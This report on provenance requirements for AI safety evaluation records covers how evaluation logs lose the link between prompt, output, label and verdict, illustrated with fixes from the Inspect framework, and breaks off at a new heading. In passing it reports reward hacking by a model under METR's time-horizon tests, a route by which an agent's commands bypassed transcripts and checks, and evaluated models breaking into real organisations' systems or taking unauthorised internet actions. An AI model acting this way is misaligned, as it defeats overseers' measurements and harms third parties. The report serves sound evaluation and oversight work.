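# Provenance requirements for AI safety evaluation records

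## What a safety evaluation records

An AI safety evaluation tests whether a model behaves harmfully. An evaluator gives the model a prompt or a task, keeps the output, and compares it with a view of what the model should have done. The input may openly ask for harm, or it may have an innocent purpose but be dangerous to get wrong. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) gives the examples of a user who asks how to injure themselves and a user who asks for the right dose of a drug. Language models can answer the same prompt differently each time, so evaluators usually ask several times and publish a rate.

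Readers see the reported rate but not the conversations behind it. Anyone who wants to check the rate has to go back to the stored files, which help only if each answer is stored with the expected behaviour and assessment that belong to it. The information that can show whether they belong together is called provenance. It covers what produced each item, what it was produced from, when, and who was responsible.

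### One test, from prompt to figure

A test starts with a prompt and usually a *reference label*, the answer or behaviour that the test's designers fixed in advance as correct. For the drug question, the label might be "state the licensed maximum and warn against exceeding it". The harness, the software that runs the test, then calls the model. The model often receives more than the prompt. The inputs listed in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) include the task instructions, the configuration of the software around the model and any system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message). These come from different parties, and it can be hard to reconstruct exactly what the model received.

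A model with access to tools may reply with a tool call, a request to search the web, run code or edit a file. The harness carries out the request and returns the result, and the model takes another step. This continues for a few steps or for thousands, until the model submits its final output or hits a limit. The final output may misdescribe what happened along the way. In Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a booking agent ends by saying that it has booked the flight. Evaluators have to check the database to find out whether the reservation exists.

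An *attempt* is one execution of one prompt or task by one model in one setting, from the first message to the final output. Everything else in an evaluation must be traceable to an attempt. Anthropic calls an attempt a trial. Inspect, the open-source evaluation framework of the UK AI Security Institute, stores "samples" and numbers their repetitions as "epochs".

The next item recorded is the *verdict*, a judge's assessment of one output. The judge can be a program, another model or a person. A program that looks for a fixed string takes little compute and gives repeatable results, but it can misjudge a good answer that uses unexpected words. A model that reads the output against a written rubric handles free text better but may return a different verdict if run again on the same output. Kirgis and colleagues therefore recommend logging the judge's input, rubric and decision alongside the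 output. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) also warns that changing the parser, the code that picks the answer out of the text, can change the scores of the same correctly generated outputs. It asks evaluators to record the extractor, the scorer, the exclusion rules and the method of aggregation.

People then check some of the outputs, which can change the result substantially. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which it expects the model to succeed with a given reliability. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was roughly 13 hours. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), human reviewers found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, meaning that the model had scored by using a shortcut its evaluators did not intend. Excluding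 those successes, which reviewers could not have identified from the totals alone, lowered the estimate to about 6 hours.

Finally, software aggregates the verdicts into a score. Inspect's *Log Files* describes a file that contains both the aggregate results and each sample's input, output, target (Inspect's word for the reference label) and score. Published results often include only the aggregate results. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a shared format for evaluation results, has one entry per evaluation with its aggregate scores. Prompts, outputs, references and individual scores go in a companion file that contributors may omit.

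### An example with 2,000 attempts

Suppose a developer writes 400 prompts and has one model attempt each of them five times, for a total of 2,000 attempts. An automated judge gives each attempt a verdict, and 200 of the verdicts are "unsafe". People review 200 outputs. The developer publishes an unsafe rate of 10%. The rest of this report uses this example.

Its 2,000 attempts form one *run*, a batch of attempts that start together under one configuration. The *record* of an attempt is everything the developer stores about it, including its input, output, reference label and judgments. The *log* is the file or store that holds the records of a run.

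| Item | Number | When it comes into being |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 400 | Before the run |
| Reference label | 400 | Usually before the run |
| Output | 2,000 | At the end of each attempt |
| Automated verdict | 2,000 | After the output |
| Human judgment | On 200 outputs | After the output, often days later |
| Unsafe rate | 1 | Last |

The totals don't show how the unsafe verdicts are distributed across prompts. The 200 unsafe verdicts could come from 40 prompts that drew an unsafe answer every time, or from 200 prompts that each drew one unsafe answer in five. The share of prompts with at least one unsafe answer could therefore be anywhere from 10% to 50%, and the published 10% is consistent with both extremes. A developer would respond to these cases quite differently, since the first involves 40 reliable failures to fix and the second involves occasional failures on half of the prompts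 tested.

The human review has the same problem. The reviewers may have read the 200 outputs that the judge labeled unsafe, in which case they could catch its false alarms but none of the harmful outputs it missed. Or they may have read 200 outputs drawn at random from all 2,000, of which the judge would have labeled about 20 unsafe. "People reviewed 200 outputs" is true in both cases, so a reader needs the records to know which sample was reviewed.

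The input, output, label and judgments in a record must all be traceable to the same attempt, even though they may be created at different times. The label may be months older than the attempt, and the reviewer may judge the output a week after it. Five attempts at a prompt also share one label. The verdict is linked to the attempt through the exact output that the judge read, and the label is linked through the prompt that the model actually received. At least ten kinds of error can break these links, and several of them do not change the published rate.

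### Three traditions of record-keeping

Scientists, web engineers and forensic examiners have all had to keep histories of this sort, for different reasons.

Workflow lineage grew out of the need to repeat a computation. A scientific result may depend on a simulation, several rounds of data processing and a statistical analysis, often on different machines. Alnasir (2026), in *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows*, writes that workflow systems make such a process explicit, automatable and repeatable. Lineage is the provenance that this software captures while it runs, showing which step produced which data from which inputs. Leo, Crusoe and colleagues (2023), in *Recording provenance of workflow runs with RO-Crate*, separate the plan of a computation from the account of what happened, which includes the parameter values, the outputs, the duration and whether the run succeeded. In the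 example, "400 prompts, five times each" is the plan. The account of what happened might show that some attempts timed out and the harness restarted them. Alnasir notes that a record of one task following another does not explain why the software chose that task over an alternative. This limit of lineage matters for models that choose their own next step.

In 2013, the World Wide Web Consortium published W3C PROV, a family of documents for exchanging provenance between systems that record it in different forms. *PROV-Overview* (Groth and Moreau, 2013) gives PROV's goal as the wide publication and interchange of provenance, and describes a common core vocabulary and constraints that let software check a history for consistency. An evaluation can easily need this kind of exchange, because the harness, the judge and the tool in which people enter their reviews may come from three suppliers,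 each with its own name for an attempt. Someone then has to record which verdict concerns which output in terms all three systems can read.

Chain of custody comes from criminal justice, where the opposing side has an incentive to claim that an item in court is not the one from the scene or has been tampered with. It is a documented, unbroken account of who held the item, when, and what they did to it. The glossary entry *chain of custody* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls for recording each person who handled the evidence, the date and time of collection or transfer, and the purpose of the transfer. NIST's forensic lexicon entry *Chain Of Custody* extends the account from the point of collection to final return or disposal. The practice has since spread to digital systems. *Chain Of Custody and Critical Infrastructure Systems* (2023), from the US cybersecurity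 agency CISA, recommends logging all transactions so that a breach leaves evidence. Chain of custody is designed for records that may be challenged, whereas lineage and PROV mostly assume that whoever writes the history is honest. This makes custody closer to the situation of a developer whose safety figures decide whether it may sell its product.

### What rests on the records

Anthropic uses safety evaluations to decide whether a model is ready to deploy, which safeguards to release with it and what the next round of safety training should address. When the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of evaluations that someone built.

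The scores also appear in system cards, where developers describe a new model and its test results, and they sometimes change after publication. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered a score on BrowseComp, a test of finding facts on the web, from 86.81% to 86.57%. This is a capability score, but a safety score would be corrected in the same way. An improved checking pipeline had flagged 11 cases in which the model solved a problem by an unintended route. Anthropic blocked the leaks and ran those problems again, and the model still solved eight of them. The difference in the score hardly matters, but Anthropic could not have found it without knowing which 11 attempts to look at. The corrected figure apparently combines attempts from two occasions, with a different list of blocked sites for each, and a reader who later opens the log needs to be able to see that.

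Outside evaluators depend on the same material, sometimes indirectly. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, so any fault in the records behind that report would have carried over into the review unnoticed. Evaluators' access is widening, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team. The company gave as its reasons that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work and wants outsiders to examine the evidence and report their conclusions.

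### Linked, unaltered, valid

Three properties of a record are easy to confuse, but none implies another. A record is *correctly linked* if all its contents belong to the attempt it is filed under. It is *unaltered* if its contents are the same as when the evaluator stored them. It is *valid* as a measurement if the result supports the claim people draw from it.

The usual check for alteration is a *digest*, a short fixed-length value that a cryptographic hash function computes from data and that in practice changes if the data changes. If a developer publishes the digest of a log on the day of the run, anyone can confirm a year later that the file is the same. But if the software filed a verdict under the wrong attempt before it computed the digest, a matching digest won't reveal the error. Conversely, somebody can change a verdict from "unsafe" to "safe" while leaving it attached to the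 right output.

Some alterations improve a record. Inspect lets a user change a score after the run, provides fields for an author and a reason, and keeps the earlier value in a history. Its documentation gives the example of correcting a score affected by a bug in a model used as a judge. A log corrected this way is no longer the original, but it is probably a more accurate measurement.

A figure can also be correct when the verdicts behind it are attached to the wrong records. If a sorting error in the example moved every verdict down by one record, with the last going to the top, there would still be 200 unsafe verdicts among 2,000, and the judge would still have found 10% of outputs unsafe. But a reviewer who opened the "unsafe" records might find mostly harmless answers, and anyone who retrained the model on those records would be correcting the wrong behaviour.

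An evaluation can be invalid even when the links and files in its record are in order. The cases that Kirgis and colleagues collect include a scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks, that led METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. Even a correct score may not support the claim based on it. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) points out that a model's ability to spot errors planted in published laboratory protocols is not direct evidence that it can help someone rescue a failed experiment. *EIO-Agents* (Bousetouane, 2026), a proposed specification for evaluation records, distinguishes where an artifact came from, which provenance can establish, from what the artifact shows about a model's behaviour. A malicious message in a transcript proves that somebody attempted an attack, but not that the agent went along with it, and a judge's opinion cannot replace a tool call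 that is missing from the trace.

Good records make such faults easier to find if they contain the right information. Kirgis and colleagues describe an agent that considers deceiving its evaluators and then answers honestly. Its output is identical to that of an agent that never considered deceiving them. A reader cannot distinguish the two agents from a log of outputs and verdicts alone, however carefully the log is linked and protected.

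## How records lose the link between input, output, label and judgment

The links in a record can break in at least ten ways. Ordinary software faults can cause nearly all of them without any dishonesty, and the best public evidence comes from the people who fix such faults. The UK AI Security Institute's (UK AISI) *Changelog* (2026) lists the changes in each release of Inspect. The entries from November 2024 to 31 October 2026 include at least one case of each kind. An entry shows that the code contained an error, but not how often the error affected results, and seldom when it first appeared. Inspect's list is long partly because its developers record their mistakes, so a framework without such a list is not necessarily more reliable.

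### 1. Label or verdict joined to the wrong attempt

Software normally uses an identifier to attach a verdict to its attempt. If the identifier is wrong or incomplete, the verdict can end up attached to a different attempt. UK AISI fixed two such faults in Inspect in October 2025. Version 0.3.138 corrected the identifier used for a sample when someone scored an old log again. Version 0.3.139 repaired a score-editing function that, in a test with several attempts per prompt, silently changed only the first attempt's score, even if a reviewer wanted to correct a later one. Records can also be mismatched within a single attempt. Until May 2026, Inspect's entry for a tool call could point to the wrong result when a model made several calls in one turn. Restarting a run can also break the link if it gives a prompt a new identifier.

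None of this need disturb the published rate. Take the run of 2,000 attempts with 200 unsafe verdicts, assume that the judge was right every time, and let a fault shuffle the verdicts among the records at random. The unsafe rate is still 10%, but each unsafe output now has only a 10% chance of drawing an unsafe verdict, so about 20 of the 200 keep one. The expected counts are:

| | Verdict "unsafe" | Verdict "safe" | Total |
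|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe output | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Safe output | 180 | 1,620 | 1,800 |
| Total | 200 | 1,800 | 2,000 |

Verdict and output agree in 20 + 1,620 cases out of 2,000, or 82%. That sounds tolerable for an automated judge, but it is exactly what chance would produce. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two sets of judgments, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

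Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the two sets were unrelated. If 10% of the verdicts in each set are "unsafe", two unrelated sets will agree on "unsafe" for 1% of outputs and on "safe" for 81%, so $p_e$ is 0.82. Kappa is therefore about zero, where 1 means perfect agreement. In any one shuffle, usually between 12 and 28 unsafe outputs keep their verdict, which puts kappa within about 0.05 of zero.

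The sorting error described earlier, which moves every verdict down by one record, can be harder to notice. Suppose the records are in order of prompt and the 200 unsafe outputs come from 40 prompts that failed all five times, none of them adjacent. Each group of five loses one unsafe verdict to the next prompt. The other 160 unsafe outputs still have an unsafe verdict, so agreement is 96% and kappa is 0.78, values that many evaluators would accept from a judge. If the unsafe outputs each come from a different prompt instead, nearly all of them lose their unsafe verdicts and kappa is about −0.1.

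Tracing a score to its source can require someone to open individual records, which can be slow. *VERA* (Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a review dashboard at the bank BNP Paribas, describes a reviewer who asked which benchmarks were behind one model's score of 0.50 for disclosing that it is an AI. Someone had to scan a 209-line log to find the ten responses that had produced the score, although the files already contained all the information needed.

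### 2. Old or cached output counted as new

To save time and money, evaluation software can cache a model's output, storing it and returning it when the same request is repeated. Reusing the stored output defeats the purpose of asking the same question several times. In October 2025, UK AISI changed Inspect so that every model call matches the cache to the current repetition.

If a cache returned each prompt's first output for its other four attempts, the developer's 2,000 records would contain only 400 separate outputs. The unsafe rate would probably still be near 10%, but its standard error would be about 1.5 percentage points, compared with about 0.7 for 2,000 independent attempts. Every prompt would also appear to fail either always or never. At a 10% rate, 40 prompts would appear to fail every time, even if the model actually failed occasionally on 200.

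Until August 2026, Inspect also cached outputs that a provider's content filter had stopped. An evaluator who had set Inspect to retry after a refusal could get the cached refusal back, and a count of refusals would then include attempts the model never made.

Records of whole runs can also become outdated. Inspect can reuse an earlier log if the task appears unchanged, but before January 2026 it didn't compare the task's version or limits, so it could reuse an old version's results for a new one. Quériaux and colleagues report that staff at BNP Paribas write the release documentation after the run. If engineers then repeat or update the run, the document on file may describe an evaluation that no longer matches the current figures.

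### 3. Output from a model or setting other than the one recorded

Inspect can run models from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. Until version 0.3.277, which UK AISI released on 6 October 2026, requests sent to these models at the same time could all receive output generated with the first request's model and settings. Anyone who tested an old and a new model at the same time might have compared one of them with itself and concluded that nothing had changed.

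Settings can fail less visibly. Before May 2026, Inspect accepted a setting for how much reasoning a model should do, but it had no effect on Claude 3.7 to 4.5 or Gemini 2.5. Model names in logs could also be incomplete. Until April 2026, logs from vLLM, a program for serving models, left out the LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes how a base model behaves. An adapter can undo a model's safety training, so for a safety test its name may matter more than the base model's.

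Providers sometimes change the model behind a name, which can make a record wrong even when the evaluator's software works correctly. DeepSeek has retired two of its V4 model names and now answers requests for them with V4.1 Flash. A log from after the switch may list a retired name beside output from V4.1 Flash.

The wrong model can also act as the judge. A September 2026 fix addressed a bug in which Inspect's built-in graders could use the wrong model when people ran a task against several models at once. A month earlier, UK AISI had added an option that requires a scorer to use its designated grader. Without this option, the scorer could fall back on the model under test, which would then grade its own output.

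### 4. Logged text differs from what was sent or received

In version 0.3.284, UK AISI fixed a fault that let the log of a model call change after the call ended. Agents sometimes edit earlier messages in their conversation, for example to shorten them. When an agent edited a message in place, the logged inputs and outputs changed too, presumably because the log and the agent shared one copy of the message in memory. A reader would then see the model's answer next to a prompt it had never received. If the agent had cut out the harmful half of a request, a compliant answer might look harmless.

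Another case involves approvers, the people or programs that vet a tool call before it runs. An approver can change a call's arguments and let it through, but before October 2026 Inspect's entry for the tool call did not record the change. Suppose a model asks to delete a folder and the approver changes the command to one that only lists the folder's contents. Both commands matter to a safety evaluator because the first shows what the model tried to do and the second shows what happened.

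Text can also disappear on its way to the model. Inspect can relay requests from outside agent programs. Until September 2026, it did not preserve the boundaries between blocks of system instructions in requests written for Anthropic's models, and Anthropic's interface then silently discarded some of the blocks. A log of what the agent program sent would have contained instructions that the model never received.

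The agent being evaluated may be able to cause a gap in the record. On 28 October 2026, UK AISI closed a route that let an agent's commands bypass both the transcript and the checks on their output. The entry for this change does not show whether any agent had used the route.

### 5. Attempts missing from the log

A crash or a full disk often leaves a file cut short. Until version 0.3.286, Inspect could read some truncated logs as empty logs without reporting an error. UK AISI's list also includes a counting error that made Inspect skip the last sample when it read all the summaries in a log. In another case, an operator ended a task early while some samples were still in the queue. The log looked complete, so the next run reused it and the queued samples never ran. A command for publishing logs could also delete the originals if the user chose a destination inside the log folder.

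Losing attempts at random barely changes a rate, but in safety tests the losses may depend on the answer. Before October 2026, Inspect treated a sample as a software failure if OpenAI blocked the response under its biological risk policy, instead of recording that a content filter had stopped it. Evaluators often leave failed samples out of their rates. If 300 of the 1,800 safe attempts in the example had ended this way, the unsafe rate would rise from 10% to 11.8% (200 of 1,700), because the most cautious responses would be missing. If a crash instead removed 100 of the unsafe attempts, the rate would fall to 5.3% (100 of 1,900). Readers can't detect either loss from the rate alone, so they need the number of attempts the developer planned as well as the number in the log.

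### 6. Wrong version of a label or rubric

A label can belong to the right prompt and still be out of date, or mean something other than its writer intended. Multiple-choice tests are prone to this because the label is often a single letter whose meaning depends on the order of the options. If a blank entry is accidentally inserted in second place, the old option B becomes C, and a label of "B" now refers to the blank. Inspect has rejected such blanks since version 0.3.287, and UK AISI had already dealt with one source of them, stray commas in data files, in August. A September 2026 fix corrected a bug that made Inspect read a label of 0 as option Z in tests with 26 or more options.

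Labels also change when someone corrects a dataset. Inspect keeps local copies of datasets from Hugging Face, and before May 2026 it did not store them separately by revision, so a request for a corrected revision could return the older copy. Suppose the regulator lowers the licensed maximum in the question about drug doses, and the dataset's authors update the label. Scoring against the old label would fail a model that gives the new maximum and pass one that gives the old, now excessive dose.

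Rubrics can also go out of date. If a developer tightens the definition of "unsafe" after people have reviewed 120 of the 200 outputs, reviewers will judge the remaining 80 by a stricter standard. Unless the record includes the rubric version used for each judgment, the two groups will look alike.

### 7. Judge saw something other than the logged output

A judge can assess only the text that the software passes to it. Some agent programs make side calls to the model, such as to generate a session title. In July 2026, UK AISI fixed a fault that let a side call replace the agent's conversation in the state Inspect tracked. In August, it fixed a variant that occurred when the agent program reworded the task prompt. A judge using this state might have read a session title, which is nearly always harmless, instead of 50 steps of an attempted break-in.

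Inspect's model judges can receive the conversation history as well as the final answer. Until August 2026, the judges received an empty history if the evaluated model had not replied. Some of these samples got no usable grade, and UK AISI notes that they may now count towards the rate.

Human reviewers usually read outputs through a viewer, which can display the wrong content even when the log is correct. Inspect's viewer has opened the wrong sample from a sorted list, a fault that UK AISI fixed in June 2025. It has also shown out-of-date contents to users who switched rapidly between samples, which UK AISI fixed in February 2026. A reviewer working quickly through 200 outputs would be especially likely to encounter the second fault. Their verdict would be stored with the right identifier and output, even though they had read a different output. To detect this later, an investigator would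 need a record of what the screen displayed.

### 8. Score changed without trace

Inspect keeps a history of score edits. Before version 0.3.286, if an editor cleared a field, such as the explanation for a score, the log later showed that field as "UNCHANGED", so a reader would have seen no sign of the deletion.

Scores can change without anyone editing them. Inspect marks a missing score as NaN ("not a number"). According to UK AISI, a fault that it fixed in August 2026 could turn these scores into 0 when Inspect retried a set of evaluations. In a test that uses 0 for "safe" and 1 for "unsafe", an attempt with a missing score would have counted as safe.

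The scoring program also changes from one version to the next. Inspect's exact-match scorer used to ignore word order, so "world hello" counted as a match for "hello world". UK AISI warns that the stricter version of August 2026 may give lower scores on existing tests. Rescoring an old log with it will change some verdicts, even though the outputs and labels are the same. The new verdicts may well be better, but anyone comparing them with the published ones needs to know which version of the scorer produced each set.

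### 9. Test environment differed from its description

A record describes the environment of an attempt mainly through its configuration and prompt, and either can be wrong about what was running. Models usually run their commands in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. In July 2026, UK AISI added a warning for cases in which Inspect silently dropped a task's sandbox settings because the chosen type of sandbox did not support them. In August, it closed a gap through which sandboxed agents could reach the web even where the evaluation had not granted web access. They could do so through tools that ran on the model provider's servers, outside the sandbox, so sealing the sandbox would not have stopped them.

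The consequences can extend beyond the evaluation. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) concerns capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the model in its prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. Irregular, an outside partner, had built the environments, and because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines did have access without either company knowing. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had reached the internet and broken into real systems belonging to three organisations.

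In one exercise, the fictional target company shared its name with the domain of an active website. When the model had trouble reaching the simulated target, it found the real company online and attacked it. The record of such a run may contain the right prompt, tool calls and outputs in the right order, and be wrong only in its description of the network. A reader who believes that description will mistake an attack on a real company for progress in the exercise.

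The count later rose to four incidents and seven runs. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed. Those runs also had internet access, and one of them, from January 2026, contained another break-in. The prompts in all four incidents said there was no internet access, so investigators could not rely on the runs' own descriptions to find the connected ones and had to look for traces of the connection, such as public IP addresses. A second search, of about 481 million transcripts, found no other case as serious.

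Checks outside the record would have exposed the mismatch sooner. Anthropic says it and its partner could have tested every path to the internet before the evaluations began and examined the network logs more thoroughly. Internet access alone is not an error of this kind. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes these incidents from one at UK AISI, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after the testers deliberately connected it.

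### 10. Verdict invented or mistaken

A judge can reach the wrong verdict even when it compares the right output with the right label. UK AISI's *Log Viewer* explains that a scoring program usually has to extract the answer from the output and then compare it with the label. The program can fail at either step, for instance by treating "1,242" and "1242.00" as different numbers. Scoring programs can also give undeserved credit. Until October 2026, two of Inspect's text-matching scorers gave full marks if the label was empty after they had standardised its text.

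When a model acts as judge, a program must also extract the verdict from the judge's text. Inspect's standard graders look for a line such as "GRADE: C" for correct or "GRADE: I" for incorrect. UK AISI has had to fix this step repeatedly. Until July 2026, Inspect marked a sample "incorrect" if it could not read the judge's answer. Until August, if the judge finished with a letter that was not among its choices, Inspect could pick up a grade mentioned earlier in the judge's reasoning. Until September, it counted the malformed grade "CI" as correct. In each case the log held a verdict that the judge had not given. Inspect now leaves such samples unscored, which avoids recording a false verdict but excludes them from the rate, so a developer should report how many there are.

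Reviewers can invent verdicts. A reviewer with 200 outputs to assess could mark them all without reading any, as some forensic analysts have reported results for drug samples they never tested. Each verdict would have the right identifier, a plausible time and a real person's name. If 180 of the 200 outputs were harmless, a reviewer who wrote "safe" every time would be right nine times out of ten, so a second reader would have to look specifically at the unsafe ones to catch the fraud.

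## Choosing the event and giving it an identifier

Several of these errors start when the same identifier matches more than one attempt. A developer can prevent many of them by deciding, before the run starts, which unit of the evaluation gets its own record and how to name it.

### Which unit to record

Suppose that the model in the example can use tools and that a typical attempt takes six model calls and five tool calls. The developer could then organise the log around any of five units:

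| Unit | Number | Can tell apart | Cannot tell apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 1 | This test and last month's | Safe and unsafe outputs in one test |
| Prompt | 400 | The drug question and the self-injury question | Five answers to the drug question |
| Attempt | 2,000 | The third and fourth answers to the drug question | The steps within one answer |
| Model call | About 12,000 | The model's plan and its final answer | Calls from two attempts, unless each call also carries the attempt's identifier |
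| Tool call | About 10,000 | A web search and a file deletion | Two attempts that used no tools |

The attempt is the best event to attach records to because the verdict and the published rate both apply to it. If only the fourth answer to the drug question is unsafe, a verdict filed under the prompt doesn't show which of the five answers it concerns. A model call is too narrow, since a judge who has read the whole conversation would have to pick one call arbitrarily. Tool calls are the worst choice for a safety test because a model that refuses at once calls no tools, so a log organised by tool call would have no entry for the refusal.

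Each model call still needs its own identifier, stored inside the attempt's record, and each tool call needs a link to the model call that requested it. Inspect has a similar structure. In October 2026, UK AISI extended it by adding the identifier of the message that each tool call came from to the steps that Inspect passes to its monitoring programs.

Long tasks make these inner identifiers more important. If an agent works for 3,000 steps and switches off a security log at step 812, the verdict "unsafe" applies to the whole attempt, but a second reviewer needs a pointer to step 812 to check it. When several agents work on one task, the record also needs an agent level between the attempt and the call, because the agents may run on different models and only one may have misbehaved. In mid-October 2026, UK AISI made it possible for code that filters model requests to identify the agent behind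 each request. Shared formats lag behind. *Every Eval Ever* only partially supports multi-agent evaluations, and each of its records describes one model.

### Four ways to name an attempt

The simplest identifier is a position, such as "line 17 of the file", but it points to a different item if the order changes. *Every Eval Ever* encountered this problem when it repeated published tests from HELM, an evaluation framework from Stanford. In one test, which asks whether two product listings describe the same item, the published run and the repeat each had 1,000 examples numbered by position. All the numbers matched, but none of the prompts did. HELM had drawn the examples from a table with a fixed random seed, and a newer version of pandas, a Python library for handling tables, ordered the rows differently, so the same seed selected different products. Matching the results by number would have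 compared answers to different questions without producing an error. *Every Eval Ever* detected the mismatch because it matched examples by a digest of the prompt and its first correct answer.

An explicit prompt identifier with an attempt number, such as "drug-dose, attempt 4", is easy to read and remains valid after reordering. Inspect uses this pair, and UK AISI's *Sample Sources* specifies that each combination may enter a task only once. But the pair is unique only within a run, because next month's run will also have a "drug-dose, attempt 4". It also doesn't change if someone rewords the prompt but keeps its identifier. People can also forget to include the attempt number. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, the function that reads one sample from a log defaults to attempt 1, so a reviewer who wants the fourth answer but supplies only the prompt's identifier will get the first.

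A random identifier avoids these collisions. The usual kind is a version 4 UUID (universally unique identifier), which contains 122 random bits. The chance that any two of 2,000 attempts share one is about 4 in 10³¹. Inspect has given each execution of a sample a UUID since version 0.3.70. But a UUID carries no information about what it names, so if a converter generates a new one whenever it copies an attempt, one attempt will look like two. Software can also generate UUIDs badly. EvalEval's *Review summary*, a set of notes from the coalition behind *Every Eval Ever*, mentions a fault that gave two different tasks, arc_easy and arc_challenge, the same UUID-based filename.

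The last option is a digest of the content. It can't identify an attempt, because identical outputs have the same digest, and safety tests produce many identical refusals. Suppose that 180 of the 400 prompts draw the same one-sentence refusal all five times, which makes 900 identical outputs. If the developer's database uses the output's digest as its key, it will keep only one of them. If the other 1,100 outputs, including the 200 unsafe ones, are all different, the unsafe rate rises from 10% to 18.2% (200 of 1,101). If the digest also includes the prompt, the database keeps one refusal for each of the 180 prompts, and the rate is still 15.6% (200 of 1,280). Adding the attempt number would separate the refusals to each prompt, but only the attempt number would distinguish them.

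A digest is still useful for checking the content of a named attempt. A developer can use a UUID as the attempt's name and store with it the run, the prompt identifier, the attempt number, and digests of the prompt and output. The prompt's digest would reveal whether a question had been reworded without getting a new identifier, and the UUID would distinguish attempts that produced identical refusals.

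### How a shuffle can defeat a retry

Inspect can retry an interrupted evaluation without repeating the finished samples. It matches each finished sample to one in the new task by identifier, which the developer can write into the dataset or leave to automatic numbering. Automatic numbering doesn't work correctly if the dataset is shuffled. If Inspect detects that its own shuffle function was used, it logs a warning and doesn't reuse the samples. It can't detect other shuffles, such as Python code that reorders the list before Inspect receives it.

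For example, a task might have three prompts: the drug question, the self-injury question and a question about mixing bleach with other cleaners. The task's code shuffles them in Python each time the task starts, and Inspect then numbers them in that order. The first run finishes two samples and then crashes.

| Number | Prompt in the first run | Prompt in the retry | Record in the new log |
|---|---|---|---|
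| 1 | Self-injury (finished) | Drug dose | Self-injury, from the first run |
| 2 | Bleach (finished) | Self-injury | Bleach, from the first run |
| 3 | Drug dose (crashed) | Bleach | Bleach, from the retry |

On the retry, Inspect finds finished samples numbered 1 and 2, reuses them and runs only number 3. The new log has three records with the right numbers, but it repeats the bleach question and omits the drug question. Inspect appears to carry over each finished sample in full, so the prompt, label and output in each record still match. A harness that carried over only the outputs would make a worse error, because it would score the self-injury answer against the label for the drug question.

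The same fault is hard to notice in the larger example. If the first run finishes all five attempts at 200 prompts before it crashes, and the retry uses a fresh random order, then on average 100 prompts will appear twice and 100 will be missing. The log will still have 400 numbers and 2,000 attempts, but anyone who has stored the prompt digests can quickly check for the fault by counting the distinct ones, which would number about 300.

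Explicit identifiers in the dataset prevent wrong matches. Fixing the random seed is a weaker remedy because a software update can change what a fixed seed selects, as the HELM case shows.

### Repeats, retries and resumed attempts

People use "retry" for several different things. The record should distinguish them by what stays the same:

| What happens | Attempt number | UUID | Link to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
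| Planned repeat of a prompt | New | New | Prompt identifier |
| Restart from the first message after a failure | Same | New | UUID of the failed attempt |
| Resumption from a saved state | Same | Same | Identifier of the saved state |
| Copy of a finished attempt in a new log | Same | Same | Identifier of the original log |
| Network request sent again within one model call | Same | Same | Identifiers of all the requests |

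Planned repeats of an evaluation can run at different times. UK AISI's *Eval Sets* explains that a developer can rerun the same command with a higher number of repetitions, and Inspect will run only the missing ones. Attempts 1 to 3 might date from March and attempts 4 and 5 from June. Each attempt therefore needs its own date and model details, even though the log groups all five together.

Rerunning samples that fail with an error can bias the result. If a developer allows retries, Inspect reruns these samples within the same evaluation and stores the earlier error in a field called `error_retries`. UK AISI's *Handling Errors* gives the example of a bug that only certain inputs trigger. Samples with those inputs get extra chances to succeed, so UK AISI advises checking whether retried samples have significantly different results from the others.

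In the earlier example, a crash removed 100 of the 200 unsafe attempts and the rate fell to 5.3%, but a reader could see that 100 attempts were missing. Suppose the cause was a bug that crashes the harness on half of all unsafe answers. If Inspect restarts each crashed attempt once, about 90 will give a safe answer, five will give an unsafe one and five will crash again. The rate is still 5.3% (105 of 1,995), but only five attempts now appear to be missing. A reader can find the other 95 only in the record of earlier errors, which is less complete than the record of a full attempt because its events start at the last model call before the error.

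When a developer retries a whole evaluation, UK AISI's Inspect writes a new log and keeps the task identifier from the old one, which links the two. But Inspect's eval sets, which run several evaluations together, delete the logs of failed runs by default once the task succeeds. This saves space but can remove the only evidence of what the model did before the failure. A safety evaluator should turn the deletion off with `--no-retry-cleanup`.

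Braintrust, a company that sells evaluation software, instead recommends in its guide *retry safe eval workers with stable row ids* that developers derive each row's identifier from something that stays the same across retries, such as the sample's identifier or a digest of its input. A retry then writes to the existing row instead of adding a duplicate, and a separate attemptId tag can show which execution wrote it. But planned repeats of one prompt also share a sample identifier and an input, so all five attempts could write to the same row unless the developer adds the attempt number to the identifier.

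Unlike a restarted sample, a resumed one keeps the model's earlier conversation. UK AISI's *inspect eval-retry* describes an option that saves the state of each sample, by default every 500,000 tokens (word fragments), so that a later retry can continue from there. The parts before and after the interruption form one attempt and should share a UUID, but the record should mark the break because the software or the model served under the same name may have changed in between. UK AISI notes that since version 0.3.287 of Inspect, a sample retried after an error resumes from its latest saved state. A log therefore needs to show whether a retried sample continued or started again from the first message.

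### Which model answered

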